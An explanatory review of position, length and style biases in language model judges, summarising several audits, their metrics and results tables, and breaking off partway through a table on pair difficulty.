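# Position, Length and Style Biases in Language Model Judges

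## What a language model judge does, and when its verdict is biased

A language model judge is a language model that picks the better of two or more answers, or scores a single answer, usually written by other language models. Developers use these judges because many chatbot requests, such as a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation for a five-year-old, have no answer key that a program could check against. People can judge the answers, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested strong language models as a substitute for human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The practice has since spread to benchmarks, model training and the quality checks that companies run on their own products.

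A language model judge's verdict can change with factors unrelated to the quality of the answers. It may reach a different verdict on two answers if their order is swapped, if one is lengthened without adding content, or if one is given headings and bullet points.

### From prompt to verdict

To get a verdict, an operator sends the judge one prompt containing an instruction, the user's question and the answer or answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent a typical prompt to seven language models. The instruction tells the model to act as an impartial judge and lists six criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must write a short explanation, then end with the letter A or B in a fixed format that a script can read. The instruction also warns against favouring an answer for its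 position, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it.

In one test item, the user asks how far the assistant is from Paris. Answer A explains that an artificial intelligence has no physical location, while answer B says in a single sentence that the assistant is not sure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked A on the grounds that B wrongly implies the assistant has a location. The researchers had also added a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer B. A planted detail like this, which should not change the verdict, is called a cue. Here it had no effect.

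A verdict is the judge's output for one request, and its form depends on the type of request. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to one question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score. Zheng and colleagues also describe grading with a reference, where the prompt includes a correct solution, for instance to a mathematics problem. In listwise ranking, the judge receives several candidates at once and puts them in order.

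In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models need 45 pairings for every question and twenty need 190. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may drift when the operator changes the judge model. Pairwise comparison has become the standard set-up in studies of bias, partly because a changed winner is easy to count.

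A cheaper kind of judge, the typed decision model, has also been available since September 2026. It returns a probability for each allowed option (say, 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B) in a single pass and writes no text. Most are ordinary language models retrained to give probabilities.

Judges have two main uses, ranking models on benchmarks and supplying rewards in training (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Justice or Prejudice?*). To rank models, benchmark developers have them answer the same questions and turn the judge's verdicts into win rates. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built for this purpose, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In training, a verdict marks which of two answers the model should become more likely to produce. A reward model, which is closely related to a judge, does the same job by giving each answer a single score.

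A judge that favours long answers moves models that happen to write at length up a leaderboard, and when used in training, it teaches a model to write at length. The bias can affect training even without reversing a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues note that when the judge's probability serves as the reward, a cue that shifts only that probability still changes the reward.

### Bias, noise and error

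A judge is biased when something that should not affect its verdicts shifts them in the same direction over many cases. Judges also make errors that are not bias. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime, and a judge compares a correct answer (no, it is 7 times 13) with a wrong one.

- Bias: the judge picks whichever answer stands first, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other.
- Noise: the judge receives the identical prompt ten times and picks the correct answer only six times.
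- Error: the judge picks the wrong answer every time and in both orders, because it takes 91 to be prime.

To tell bias apart from random variation and inaccuracy, a researcher has to repeat the same prompt unchanged, run it again with one thing changed, and know the right verdict independently. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict on every repetition, so it would do very well on a test of repeatability alone. It would also look accurate if the better answer always came first. If a researcher swaps the answers only once and the winner changes, the change could be due to chance.

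Position bias is a systematic preference for an answer because of its position. Two measures describe how a judge reacts when the two answers in a pair swap places. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes, and position consistency is the share whose winner stays the same. Neither measures position bias exactly, because neither depends on which position the judge favored. For example, if 20 of 100 pairs flip and the judge picked whichever answer came first in all 20, it leans towards the first position. If it picked whichever came first in 10 of them and whichever came second in the other 10, the flip rate is still 20%, but the judge has no overall lean. Some of the flips may also be noise.

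Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a preference for longer (or shorter) answers beyond what their content justifies. Style bias is a preference for a format, wording or tone when the content is the same. Both definitions depend on a judgement about what ought to count, which is hard to make in practice because a longer answer often does contain more and a numbered list can be easier to follow. Researchers therefore try to keep the content the same, for example by padding an answer with words that add no information. Even then, some readers may prefer the padded or formatted version, and whether a preference that people share should be called a bias is open to dispute.

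The effect of a judge's bias also depends on the quality gap, which is how much better one answer is than the other on a human or statistical scale. A slight preference for the answer shown first can decide the verdict when the gap is small and leave it unchanged when the gap is large.

### How the problem got its names

Researchers were already using language models as judges when Zheng and colleagues published what they called the first systematic study of the method in 2023. Their terms position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias are still used. They borrowed the last from social psychology to describe a judge's possible preference for its own answers. They also devised a test for each bias. For position, they had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question of MT-Bench twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed each pair to the judge in both orders. For verbosity,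 they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and placed the rephrased list before the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list with no new information. For self-enhancement, they compared each judge's win rates with those of human voters, but had too little data to show whether the effect was real. They still favoured the method overall, because GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

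### Four audits of many judges

Later audits covered more biases and more judges. Four of these audits differ in design, so their numbers mean different things.

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). They start from a prompt whose better answer is known, change one thing in it, and compare the judge's verdicts before and after. They tested six judge models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The table lists the twelve biases and the change meant to expose each. The judge compares pairs of answers for most of the biases, but gives scores for self-enhancement and refinement awareness.

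| Bias in CALM | What changes | Rerun by Lukassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The two answers trade places | Yes |
| Verbosity | The worse answer gets padding | Yes, and also with padding on the better answer |
| Compassion fade | Model names replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" | Yes, with the stronger model's name on the worse answer |
| Bandwagon | A sentence claims that most people prefer one answer | Yes, always in favour of the worse answer |
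| Distraction | A sentence describes what one assistant likes to eat | Yes |
| Fallacy oversight | The better answer keeps its result but loses its logic | Yes |
| Authority | One answer gains an invented citation | Yes, on each answer in turn |
| Sentiment | One answer takes on a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone | Yes |
| Diversity | A note gives one assistant an identity, such as "refugee" | Yes, with "software engineer" as a neutral control |
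| Chain of thought | The judge first solves the question itself | No |
| Self-enhancement | The judge scores its own answer, and other models score it too | No |
| Refinement awareness | The judge learns that an answer is a revision | No |

The questions come from three sets. The first has 500 items from mathematics and science tests, for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote both a good answer and a worse one that reaches the same correct result. The second has 439 items from public collections of preferred and rejected answers, and the third is only for testing refinement awareness. Ye and colleagues report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change, and a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the prompt is simply repeated.

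CALM's main weakness is that its automatic rewrites can change more than the one property under test. Lukassen and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo produced the padding, broken reasoning, emotional tones and citations, though a diagram in the original paper credits GPT-4o. The angry version of an answer about the price of two cars begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A judge that marks this down may be reacting to the anger, or to a loss of clarity that a fair reader would also mark down. The released data are also flawed. The better answer always comes first, which would make a judge that favours the first position look better than it is, and most of the invented citations belong to other questions.

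Lukassen and colleagues repeated nine of the twelve tests in October 2026. They left out chain of thought, self-enhancement and refinement awareness because a typed decision model writes neither reasoning nor answers of its own. Their judges are five language models of 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), two older ones that CALM had also tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), and eight typed decision models. Two of the eight derive from Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared with their parent. Lukassen and colleagues put the better answer first in only half of the items and generated new citations. They also added three tests: padding on the better answer, a citation on the better answer, and the neutral identity note. The first two matter because a judge that marks down answers with citations will look robust, even accurate, if the citation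 is always on the worse answer. Every judge received 13,251 altered prompts once and 972 originals twice.

The double sending is there to separate bias from noise. In CALM's own figures, a note about an assistant's identity left 85.5% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts unchanged, which looks like a bias until one learns that a plain repetition left 85.6% unchanged. Lukassen and colleagues therefore compute the excess, the share of verdicts that a cue changes beyond those that change when the same prompt is simply sent again. With RR for the robustness rate and CR for the consistency rate,

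E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

In one worked example, chance changes 10 verdicts in 100 and a cue changes 20. There are only two possible verdicts, so a verdict that changes twice ends up the same. Chance therefore undoes about 2 of the cue's 20 changes and adds about 8 among the other 80 verdicts. The researcher sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, subtracts the 10 that occur when the same prompts are repeated, and gets an excess of 16. In general, if the cue changes a verdict with probability q and chance does so independently with probability r, the excess is q(1 − 2r). The excess therefore understates a cue's effect on a noisy judge, provided that chance changes verdicts as often on altered prompts as on repeated ones.

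Fallacy oversight needs a different formula because breaking the reasoning of the better answer makes it the worse one, so the verdict should change. Here the excess measures the verdicts that stay the same, again corrected for chance (RR + CR − 1). The researchers call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 5 verdicts in 100. This rule excludes tiny effects, but the threshold is a matter of choice, and they also report the counts for thresholds of 2 and 10.

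The rerun shares CALM's weakness because it reuses the old rewrites for tone, padding and broken reasoning without adding a human check. Some of its new citations are also implausible, so a judge may be right to discount them.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie, so any preference counts as bias. The pairs fall into four groups of 50. In the first, the two answers are identical. In the second, one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with no new facts. In the third, one answer is in markdown (the simple markup behind headings, bold type and bullet points) and the other gives the same content in plain prose. In the fourth, the answers come from two different companies' models. The paper tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B as judges, and compares nine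 ways of correcting their biases.

The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer that the suspected bias would favour, minus the share for its rival. It runs from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the longer answer in 30 of 50 pairs, the shorter in 10, and calls 10 ties scores (30 − 10)/50 = +0.4. Unlike a flip rate, the score shows which answer the judge favours. Soumik added 25 pairs that compare a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. A tie would be wrong for these pairs, which test whether a judge can still recognise real completeness.

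With 50 pairs per bias, the scores are rough. A judge that never declared a tie and chose between the two answers by coin toss would score between about −0.28 and +0.28 in 95% of such samples, so only large scores are strong evidence of bias. A later revision enlarged the set to 375 pairs, including mirrored copies of the style pairs so that position bias could not be mistaken for style bias. It is also debatable whether "tie" is always the right verdict. An answer expanded with filler is arguably worse than the short version, and Soumik treats a mild preference for the short version as a sign of sensitivity to quality, although it produces a negative bias score.

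*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest of the four audits, uses answers from existing benchmarks without altering them. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert labels, JudgeBench supplied 350 with labels based on objective correctness, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 between preferred and rejected answers. Only some of the verdicts bear on bias, because the researchers used many of them just to compare the judges with human labels. For 16 of the judges, they also repeated each request three to five times, with the answers in both orders, to measure how often a judge agrees with itself.

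Norman and colleagues measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Each answer appears first exactly once, so an unbiased judge should give the first slot half of the wins, whatever the quality of the answers. The position bias is the distance from one half, so a judge that gives the first slot 60% of the wins scores 0.10. The measure has no sign, so it cannot show which slot the judge favours. For length, they compute the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict. The answers are natural rather than padded, so a longer one may also be better, and the correlation cannot separate the two effects. By both repeating comparisons and swapping the order, they look for judges that reproduce their own verdicts almost perfectly but are still biased, which they call the consistency–bias paradox.

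The audit's main limitation is that the researchers tested every judge with the same comparison prompt. A judge's biases can depend on the wording of the rubric, and a single prompt can't measure that effect. The researchers also turned off built-in reasoning for seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep conditions alike, so the results don't describe how those models behave with reasoning on.

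## Experiments that show the same two answers in both orders

Researchers can test a judge for position bias by showing it the same two answers in both orders. The first prompt puts answer X in slot A and answer Y in slot B. The second swaps X and Y and leaves everything else in place, including the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". Because the text of each answer is unchanged, a judge that goes by content should pick the same winner both times.

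The researcher translates the judge's slot choices back into answers. A judge that replies "A" and then "B" has picked X both times. A judge that replies "A" twice has picked X and then Y, favouring the first slot. A judge that replies "B" twice has picked Y and then X, favouring the second. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, call a preference for the first slot primacy and a preference for the second recency.

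### From flips to a preference for one slot

The table below compares five invented judges. Each judges the same 100 pairs in both orders and cannot declare a tie. "Lean" is how far the first slot's share of all 200 verdicts is from one half, which is how Norman and colleagues measure position bias.

| What the judge does | Flips to first slot | Flips to second slot | Flip rate | Lean | Preference fairness | First slot's share of flips | Same verdict when the prompt is resent |
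|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on 48 close pairs | 12 | 12 | 24% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 76% |
| Picks the first answer on 12 close pairs and the second on 12 others | 12 | 12 | 24% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Picks the first answer on 24 close pairs | 24 | 0 | 24% | 0.12 | −0.24 | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the first answer on 2 close pairs | 2 | 0 | 2% | 0.01 | −0.02 | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | −1 | 100% | 100% |

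The first three judges change their verdicts equally often when the two answers are swapped, but only the third favours one position. The last judge ignores the answers and gives the same verdict each time a comparison is repeated in the same order.

The lean follows from a count. Let n be the number of pairs, f the number of flips to the first slot and s the number of flips to the second. A pair with a stable winner gives the first slot one win out of two, because the winner stands first once. A flip to the first slot gives it two wins, and a flip to the second gives it none. So

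P(first wins) = 1/2 + (f − s) / 2n,

while the flip rate is (f + s) / n. The lean can therefore never exceed half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit only when every flip goes to the same slot.

Earlier studies often reported the first slot's share of the flips, f / (f + s), on its own. Shi and colleagues object that this penalises very consistent judges. The fourth judge in the table flips on only 2 pairs in 100 but gets 100%, the same as the judge that always picks the first answer. Their own measure, preference fairness, multiplies each count of flips by its share of all flips, subtracts the first slot's product from the second's, and rescales the result to run from −1 (every pair flips to the first slot) to 1 (every pair flips to the second). When ties are not allowed, the raw score s²/(f + s) − f²/(f + s) simplifies to s − f, and the rescaled score is (s − f) / n. Its size is twice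 the lean, and its sign shows which slot the judge favours, which a plain distance from one half does not.

None of these measures separates the coin-tosser in the first row from the judge in the second. Doing so requires resending the unchanged prompt. Shi and colleagues compute repetition stability, the share of trials that gave the most common verdict, averaged over all prompts. A judge that answers "A" in seven of ten trials scores 0.7 on that prompt. The excess used by Lukassen and colleagues also separates the two judges, but by subtraction. It would be 0 for the coin-tosser and 24 in 100 for the judge in the second row.

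Ties affect the measurement of position bias. Suppose a judge has no preference for either slot and calls a quarter of its verdicts ties. The first slot then wins 37.5% of all verdicts, and comparing that share with one half would wrongly suggest a sizeable position bias of 0.125. Leaving ties out of the denominator gives exactly one half. Swapping the answers can also turn a win into a tie, which some studies count as a flip and others might count as half a flip.

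Showing the answers in only one order cannot separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position, however many pairs the researcher collects. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model in which a judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning) are the sum of a preference for the content and a constant order effect β for the answer shown first. If the judge picks X 73% of the time when X is shown first, the log-odds are about 1, which could come from the preference, the order effect or any mixture of the two. If X still wins 73% of the time when shown second, the judge prefers X and there is no order effect. If X wins only 27% of the time when shown second, the judge favors the first position and has no preference between the answers.

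### Two identical answers

A stricter test puts the same text in both slots. Neither answer is better, so any preference is for a slot, and the researcher needs no human labels. Soumik used 50 such pairs, and the bias score was at most 0.04 in absolute value for all five judges, which is a net difference of two verdicts. Soumik concludes that position bias has become negligible in current models.

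A test with identical answers can miss position bias. Zheng and colleagues found that the three judges they tested in 2023 always called identical answers a tie, but showed a strong position bias when the answers differed slightly. A judge that can recognize that the two texts are the same, and has a tie option, can choose the tie and avoid revealing a preference. Passing the test therefore rules out only the crudest form of the bias, in which the judge picks a slot even when the answers are identical. Soumik similarly distinguishes position bias (a preference for a slot) from position sensitivity (verdicts that change with the order), and finds that swapping the answers affects results on real pairs even where the score on identical pairs is close to zero.

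### Judges of 2023 and 2024

The first large effects came from pairs that were hard to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues used two similar GPT-3.5 answers to each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions. They also reran the test with the assistants renamed in the prompt, to check whether a judge favored a position or a name. The last column of the table is computed from their figures, and the small remainder in some rows is output that did not follow the required format.

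| Judge | Prompt | Same result in both orders | Favours first slot | Favours second slot | First slot's share of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Default | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Claude-v1 | Renamed | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | Default | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | Renamed | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | Default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 86% |
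| GPT-4 | Renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% | 85% |

With the default prompt, all three judges favoured the first slot. Renaming the assistants barely changed GPT-4's results but reversed Claude-v1's, and Zheng and colleagues interpret the reversal as a preference for the name "Assistant A". Swapping the answers alone cannot separate a position bias from a name bias, because each slot normally keeps the same label. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the test is hard, since even people sometimes could not distinguish the answers.

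*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared different models' answers to 80 questions. The prompt asked the judge to score both answers from 1 to 10 and told it not to let their order affect its judgement. When GPT-4 judged Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, against ChatGPT, Vicuna won 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. The result changed with the order on 37 of the 80 questions. When ChatGPT itself was the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, and the result changed on 66 questions.

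GPT-4 was much more consistent when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. It changed its result on 4 of the 80 questions when the answers swapped places, and it gave Vicuna 92.5% of the wins whether Vicuna's answer came first or second. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger gap in quality between the two models. ChatGPT still changed its result on 42 of the 80 questions.

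Both studies found that GPT-4 favoured the first slot. For GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, Zheng and colleagues found a strong preference for the first slot, and Wang and colleagues found one for the second. Zheng and colleagues asked for a winner or a tie and used two answers from a single model. Wang and colleagues asked for two scores, written before any explanation, and used answers from different models. The favoured slot therefore depends on more than the judge model, but neither study varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

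Shi and colleagues confirmed this at a larger scale. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, and collected more than 150,000 verdicts on answers from about 40 models. Some prompts forced a choice between two options and others allowed a tie. The more capable judges reliably gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated, so chance could not explain why their verdicts flipped when the answers were swapped. The size of the bias varied between judges and between tasks, and the same judge could favour the first slot on one task and the second on another. The bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and very little on the length of the text in the prompt. Judges with similar overall position consistency still disagreed about individual pairs, and those pairs were also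 the most prone to position bias.

In this exploratory study, the researchers collected the verdicts first and looked for explanatory factors afterwards. The finding about the direction of the bias still matters to anyone who hopes to correct a judge with a fixed adjustment, because an adjustment fitted on one task may have the wrong sign on another.

### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Norman and colleagues cover the widest range of recent judges. They ran the swap test on MT-Bench pairs, which now come from many models and include easy comparisons. The table shows ten of their 21 judges. Test–retest reliability measures how far a judge agrees with itself over repeated runs, corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues did not measure both this and the flip rate for every judge.

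| Judge | Released | Lean | Flip rate | Test–retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 0.917 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 0.932 |
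| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 0.916 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B resemble the invented judges above. They flip on 18.1% and 18.9% of pairs, but MiniMax has almost no lean and Qwen has the largest in the audit. An operator who checked only test–retest reliability, which measures how consistently a judge repeats its verdicts, would rank Qwen first and Gemini 2.5 Flash second among the 17 judges with this measure, although these two have the largest leans of all. Norman and colleagues recommend checking that the lean is below 0.10 before treating a reliability above 0.95 as a good sign.

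Newer judges are not uniformly better. The average lean was about 0.05 for the four judges released in 2024, 0.07 for the nine from 2025 and 0.03 for the eight from 2026, but individual judges varied widely in both 2025 and 2026. The lean of OpenAI's main models increased from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Before running the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted a lean below 0.05 for three judges built to reason before they answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the prediction, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. The test was not quite fair because the researchers had switched the reasoning off or cut it to a minimum.

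Lukassen and colleagues found a much clearer change over time. On their 439 pairs from public preference data, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for the five language model judges of 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges. By their rule, none of the 2026 judges has a position bias. An excess of 6 per 100 corresponds to a lean of about 0.03 if all the extra flips favor the same slot, and less otherwise.

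By contrast, all eight typed decision models show position bias in the same test, even though they are told to ignore the order. Jev 1.13, from TypeSafe, has an excess of 8 in 100, and Tev1 4B, a small open model from Together AI, has an excess of 24 in 100. Two other studies that Lukassen and colleagues cite found that swapping the answers changes between 3.7% and 11.1% of Jev's verdicts, which is consistent with its result here.

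A judge can give consistent verdicts and still have a position bias. When Lukassen and colleagues sent Tev1 the same prompts again, it gave the same verdict every time, to within rounding, but when they swapped the answers, about a quarter of its verdicts changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when the same prompts were repeated, but showed no position bias beyond that variation.

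Counting flips also understates the effect of order for models that return probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for the median typed decision model, swapping the order on roughly one prompt in five shifted the probability by over 0.10 without reversing the verdict. Outright flips were about equally common. Claimed majorities, citations and emotional tone had a similar effect.

Qwen3.8-27B passed the position test, but Perplexity Decider and Clef, the two typed decision models built on it, both failed. Lukassen and colleagues name four possible reasons, which their experiment cannot separate: the retraining, the form of the request, the lack of an explanation before the verdict, and the way the verdict is read from the probabilities.

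Zhang and colleagues converted SummEval, a collection of summaries scored by experts and crowdworkers, into pairwise comparisons and had GPT-4o-mini judge them in both orders. Their method detected a systematic order effect there too, so the problem extends beyond chatbot answers, although this finding concerns a small model from 2024.

### Why the numbers disagree

Gemini 2.5 Flash scores at most 0.04 in Soumik's test and 0.125 in Norman and colleagues' test. The difference is larger than it looks, because Soumik's score can reach 1, while the lean that Norman and colleagues measure can reach only 0.5. Without ties, a lean of 0.125 equals 0.25 on Soumik's scale.

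Much of the difference comes from the task. A judge with a tie option can call two identical answers a tie, but on real pairs it has to compare different answers, and their order can change the verdict. Difficulty has a similar effect between benchmarks. Across the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran on both, the average flip rate rises from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose labels rest on objective correctness. GPT-4o-mini goes from 12.7% to 38.0% and Llama 3.3 70B from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agree best with JudgeBench's labels, flip less often there than on MT-Bench (2.2% and 2.0%).

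Some of the 0.125 lean may come from ties. When a judge must pick a winner, the lean cannot exceed half the flip rate, but it does for 9 of the 17 judges with both figures. For Qwen 3 8B, the lean of 0.192 exceeds the entire flip rate of 0.189. MT-Bench allows ties, and Norman and colleagues define the lean as the chance that the first slot wins minus one half, which doesn't specify how to count them. If a tie counts as the first slot not winning, a judge with no favoured slot that called a quarter of its verdicts ties would score exactly 0.125. If ties are left out, Qwen would have to call at least half of its verdicts ties to produce the reported figures. The lean and the flip rate also come from separate runs, in which the judges may have behaved differently. Until someone recounts the raw verdicts, the flip rates are the safer evidence that order changes the results, and the leans are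 weak evidence of how strongly a judge favours a slot.

The prompt matters as well. Claude-v1's favoured slot changed with the assistants' names, and the recent studies all used different prompts. Soumik asked for a verdict with reasoning in a structured format, Norman and colleagues used one comparison template throughout, and Lukassen and colleagues asked for a short explanation first and offered no tie. Two of their judges also reasoned at a low setting that the researchers could not turn off. All three studies tested GPT-4o. Its score on identical answers was at most 0.04, its lean on MT-Bench was 0.045, and at least 21 of 100 verdicts on preference data changed with the order beyond chance. These numbers can all be right, because if 21 pairs in 100 flip, the lean can be anything from 0 to about 0.1, depending on how evenly the flips are split between the slots.

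Model size explains some of the remaining variation. An 8-billion-parameter model leans most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leans far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Norman and colleagues allowed Pro up to 128 thinking tokens and Flash none. Size does not explain why GPT-5.4 (0.083) leans more than GPT-5.4-mini (0.013), which agrees less well with the human labels on all three benchmarks.

Other evidence casts doubt on the claim that position bias has nearly disappeared. Soumik cites Bellibatlu's *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords prompts without changing their meaning. In that benchmark, eight of nine judges always answered "A" on pairwise tasks. None of the studies above found such extreme bias in a recent language model judge, and nobody has run the different prompts on the same pairs to find out why the results differ.

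The direction of the bias in the newest judges is also largely unknown. Soumik's score has a sign but is too close to zero to show much about direction, the lean reported by Norman and colleagues leaves out the sign, and the excess has no sign. For GPT-5.4, the most biased of the 2026 models in the Norman audit, the published figure does not show whether an answer gains from being first or second.

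## Position bias when the two answers are close in quality

A judge's flip rate depends on which pairs it receives. GPT-4, for example, flipped far less often when it compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca than when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT. A model with two quantities explains the difference:

P(first answer wins) = σ(Δ + β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The quality gap Δ is the strength of the first answer minus the strength of the second, and the order effect β is a constant that the judge adds for the answer shown first. Both are in log-odds, and the logistic function σ turns their sum into the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. Without β, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank items from pairwise comparisons.

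Suppose β = 0.5 and answer X is better than the other answer by Δ. The judge picks X with probability σ(Δ + 0.5) when X comes first and σ(Δ − 0.5) when X comes second.

| How much better X is (Δ) | X wins when shown first | X wins when shown second | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 11 |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 5 |

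The order effect is equally strong in every row, but the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The effect therefore changes many verdicts when the two answers are close in quality and few when one is much better.

How this produces flips depends on whether the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. If it does, the percentages describe many pairs with the same true gap, and the judge's error in estimating the gap is fixed for each pair. A verdict flips only if the judge's estimate of the gap lies between −β and β. The last column gives the share of pairs that flip, which is 24% when the answers are equally good and 5% when one is three units better. A judge that draws a fresh verdict each time would flip on half of all even pairs with no order effect, and on 53% with β = 0.5, so its flip rate on close pairs is almost no help in estimating β.

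In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open judges, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.1-8B, at settings that remove random variation. Resending 100 prompts unchanged altered no verdicts, while swapping the order of the two answers altered between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

A constant β is a simplification, since the favoured slot can change from task to task. β also matters only relative to the gaps in quality. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates position bias from the effect of quality, using 500 comparisons per judge with a fixed reference answer and a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Judges from DeepSeek and Qwen slightly preferred the second slot, but after correcting for position, their preferences still followed the quality gaps scored by GPT-4. The third judge, Nemotron, preferred the first slot,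 and this preference dominated its verdicts.

### Measuring the gap from win rates

To test whether the gap matters in practice, Shi and colleagues compared every candidate model with one fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. They counted a win when the judge picked the candidate in both orders, and half a win when it declared a tie in both orders or flipped. With n questions,

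win rate = (wins + ½ (ties + flips)) / n, and quality gap = |win rate − ½|.

A candidate with six wins, two flips and two losses on ten questions has a win rate of 0.7 and a gap of 0.2.

On both benchmarks, each judge's position consistency was lowest for candidates that won about half the time and rose as the win rate moved towards 0 or 1. The judges' preference for one position also tended to shrink as the quality gap between the answers grew, though less clearly. The GPT judges' preference stayed near zero on MT-Bench whatever the gap. Individual results often departed from the trend.

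Part of the trend follows from how the gap is defined. A flip counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards one half, so the gap can never exceed half the position consistency. If a judge flips on 40% of questions, the gap can't be above 0.3, even if people would find the answers far apart in quality. The gap also describes a candidate's average over a set of questions, so it can't show which individual pairs were close. Human ratings of each text avoid both problems.

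### Six judges on human-rated texts

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used two collections of such ratings. CLEAR contains English school texts that teachers compared in pairs, picking the one students would find easier to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays with scores from 1 to 6. The researchers took 200 texts from each and had six small judges compare pairs in both orders. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each judge's verdicts and compared it with the human ranking.

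In the table, close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in human ratings, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest. The last column gives a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Corpus and judge | Consistency, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | First slot's share of flips | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
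| CLEAR: GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.69 |
| CLEAR: GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 97% | 0.83 |
| CLEAR: Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 89% | 0.76 |
| CLEAR: Ministral-3-14B | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 89% | 0.79 |
| CLEAR: Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 100% | 0.68 |
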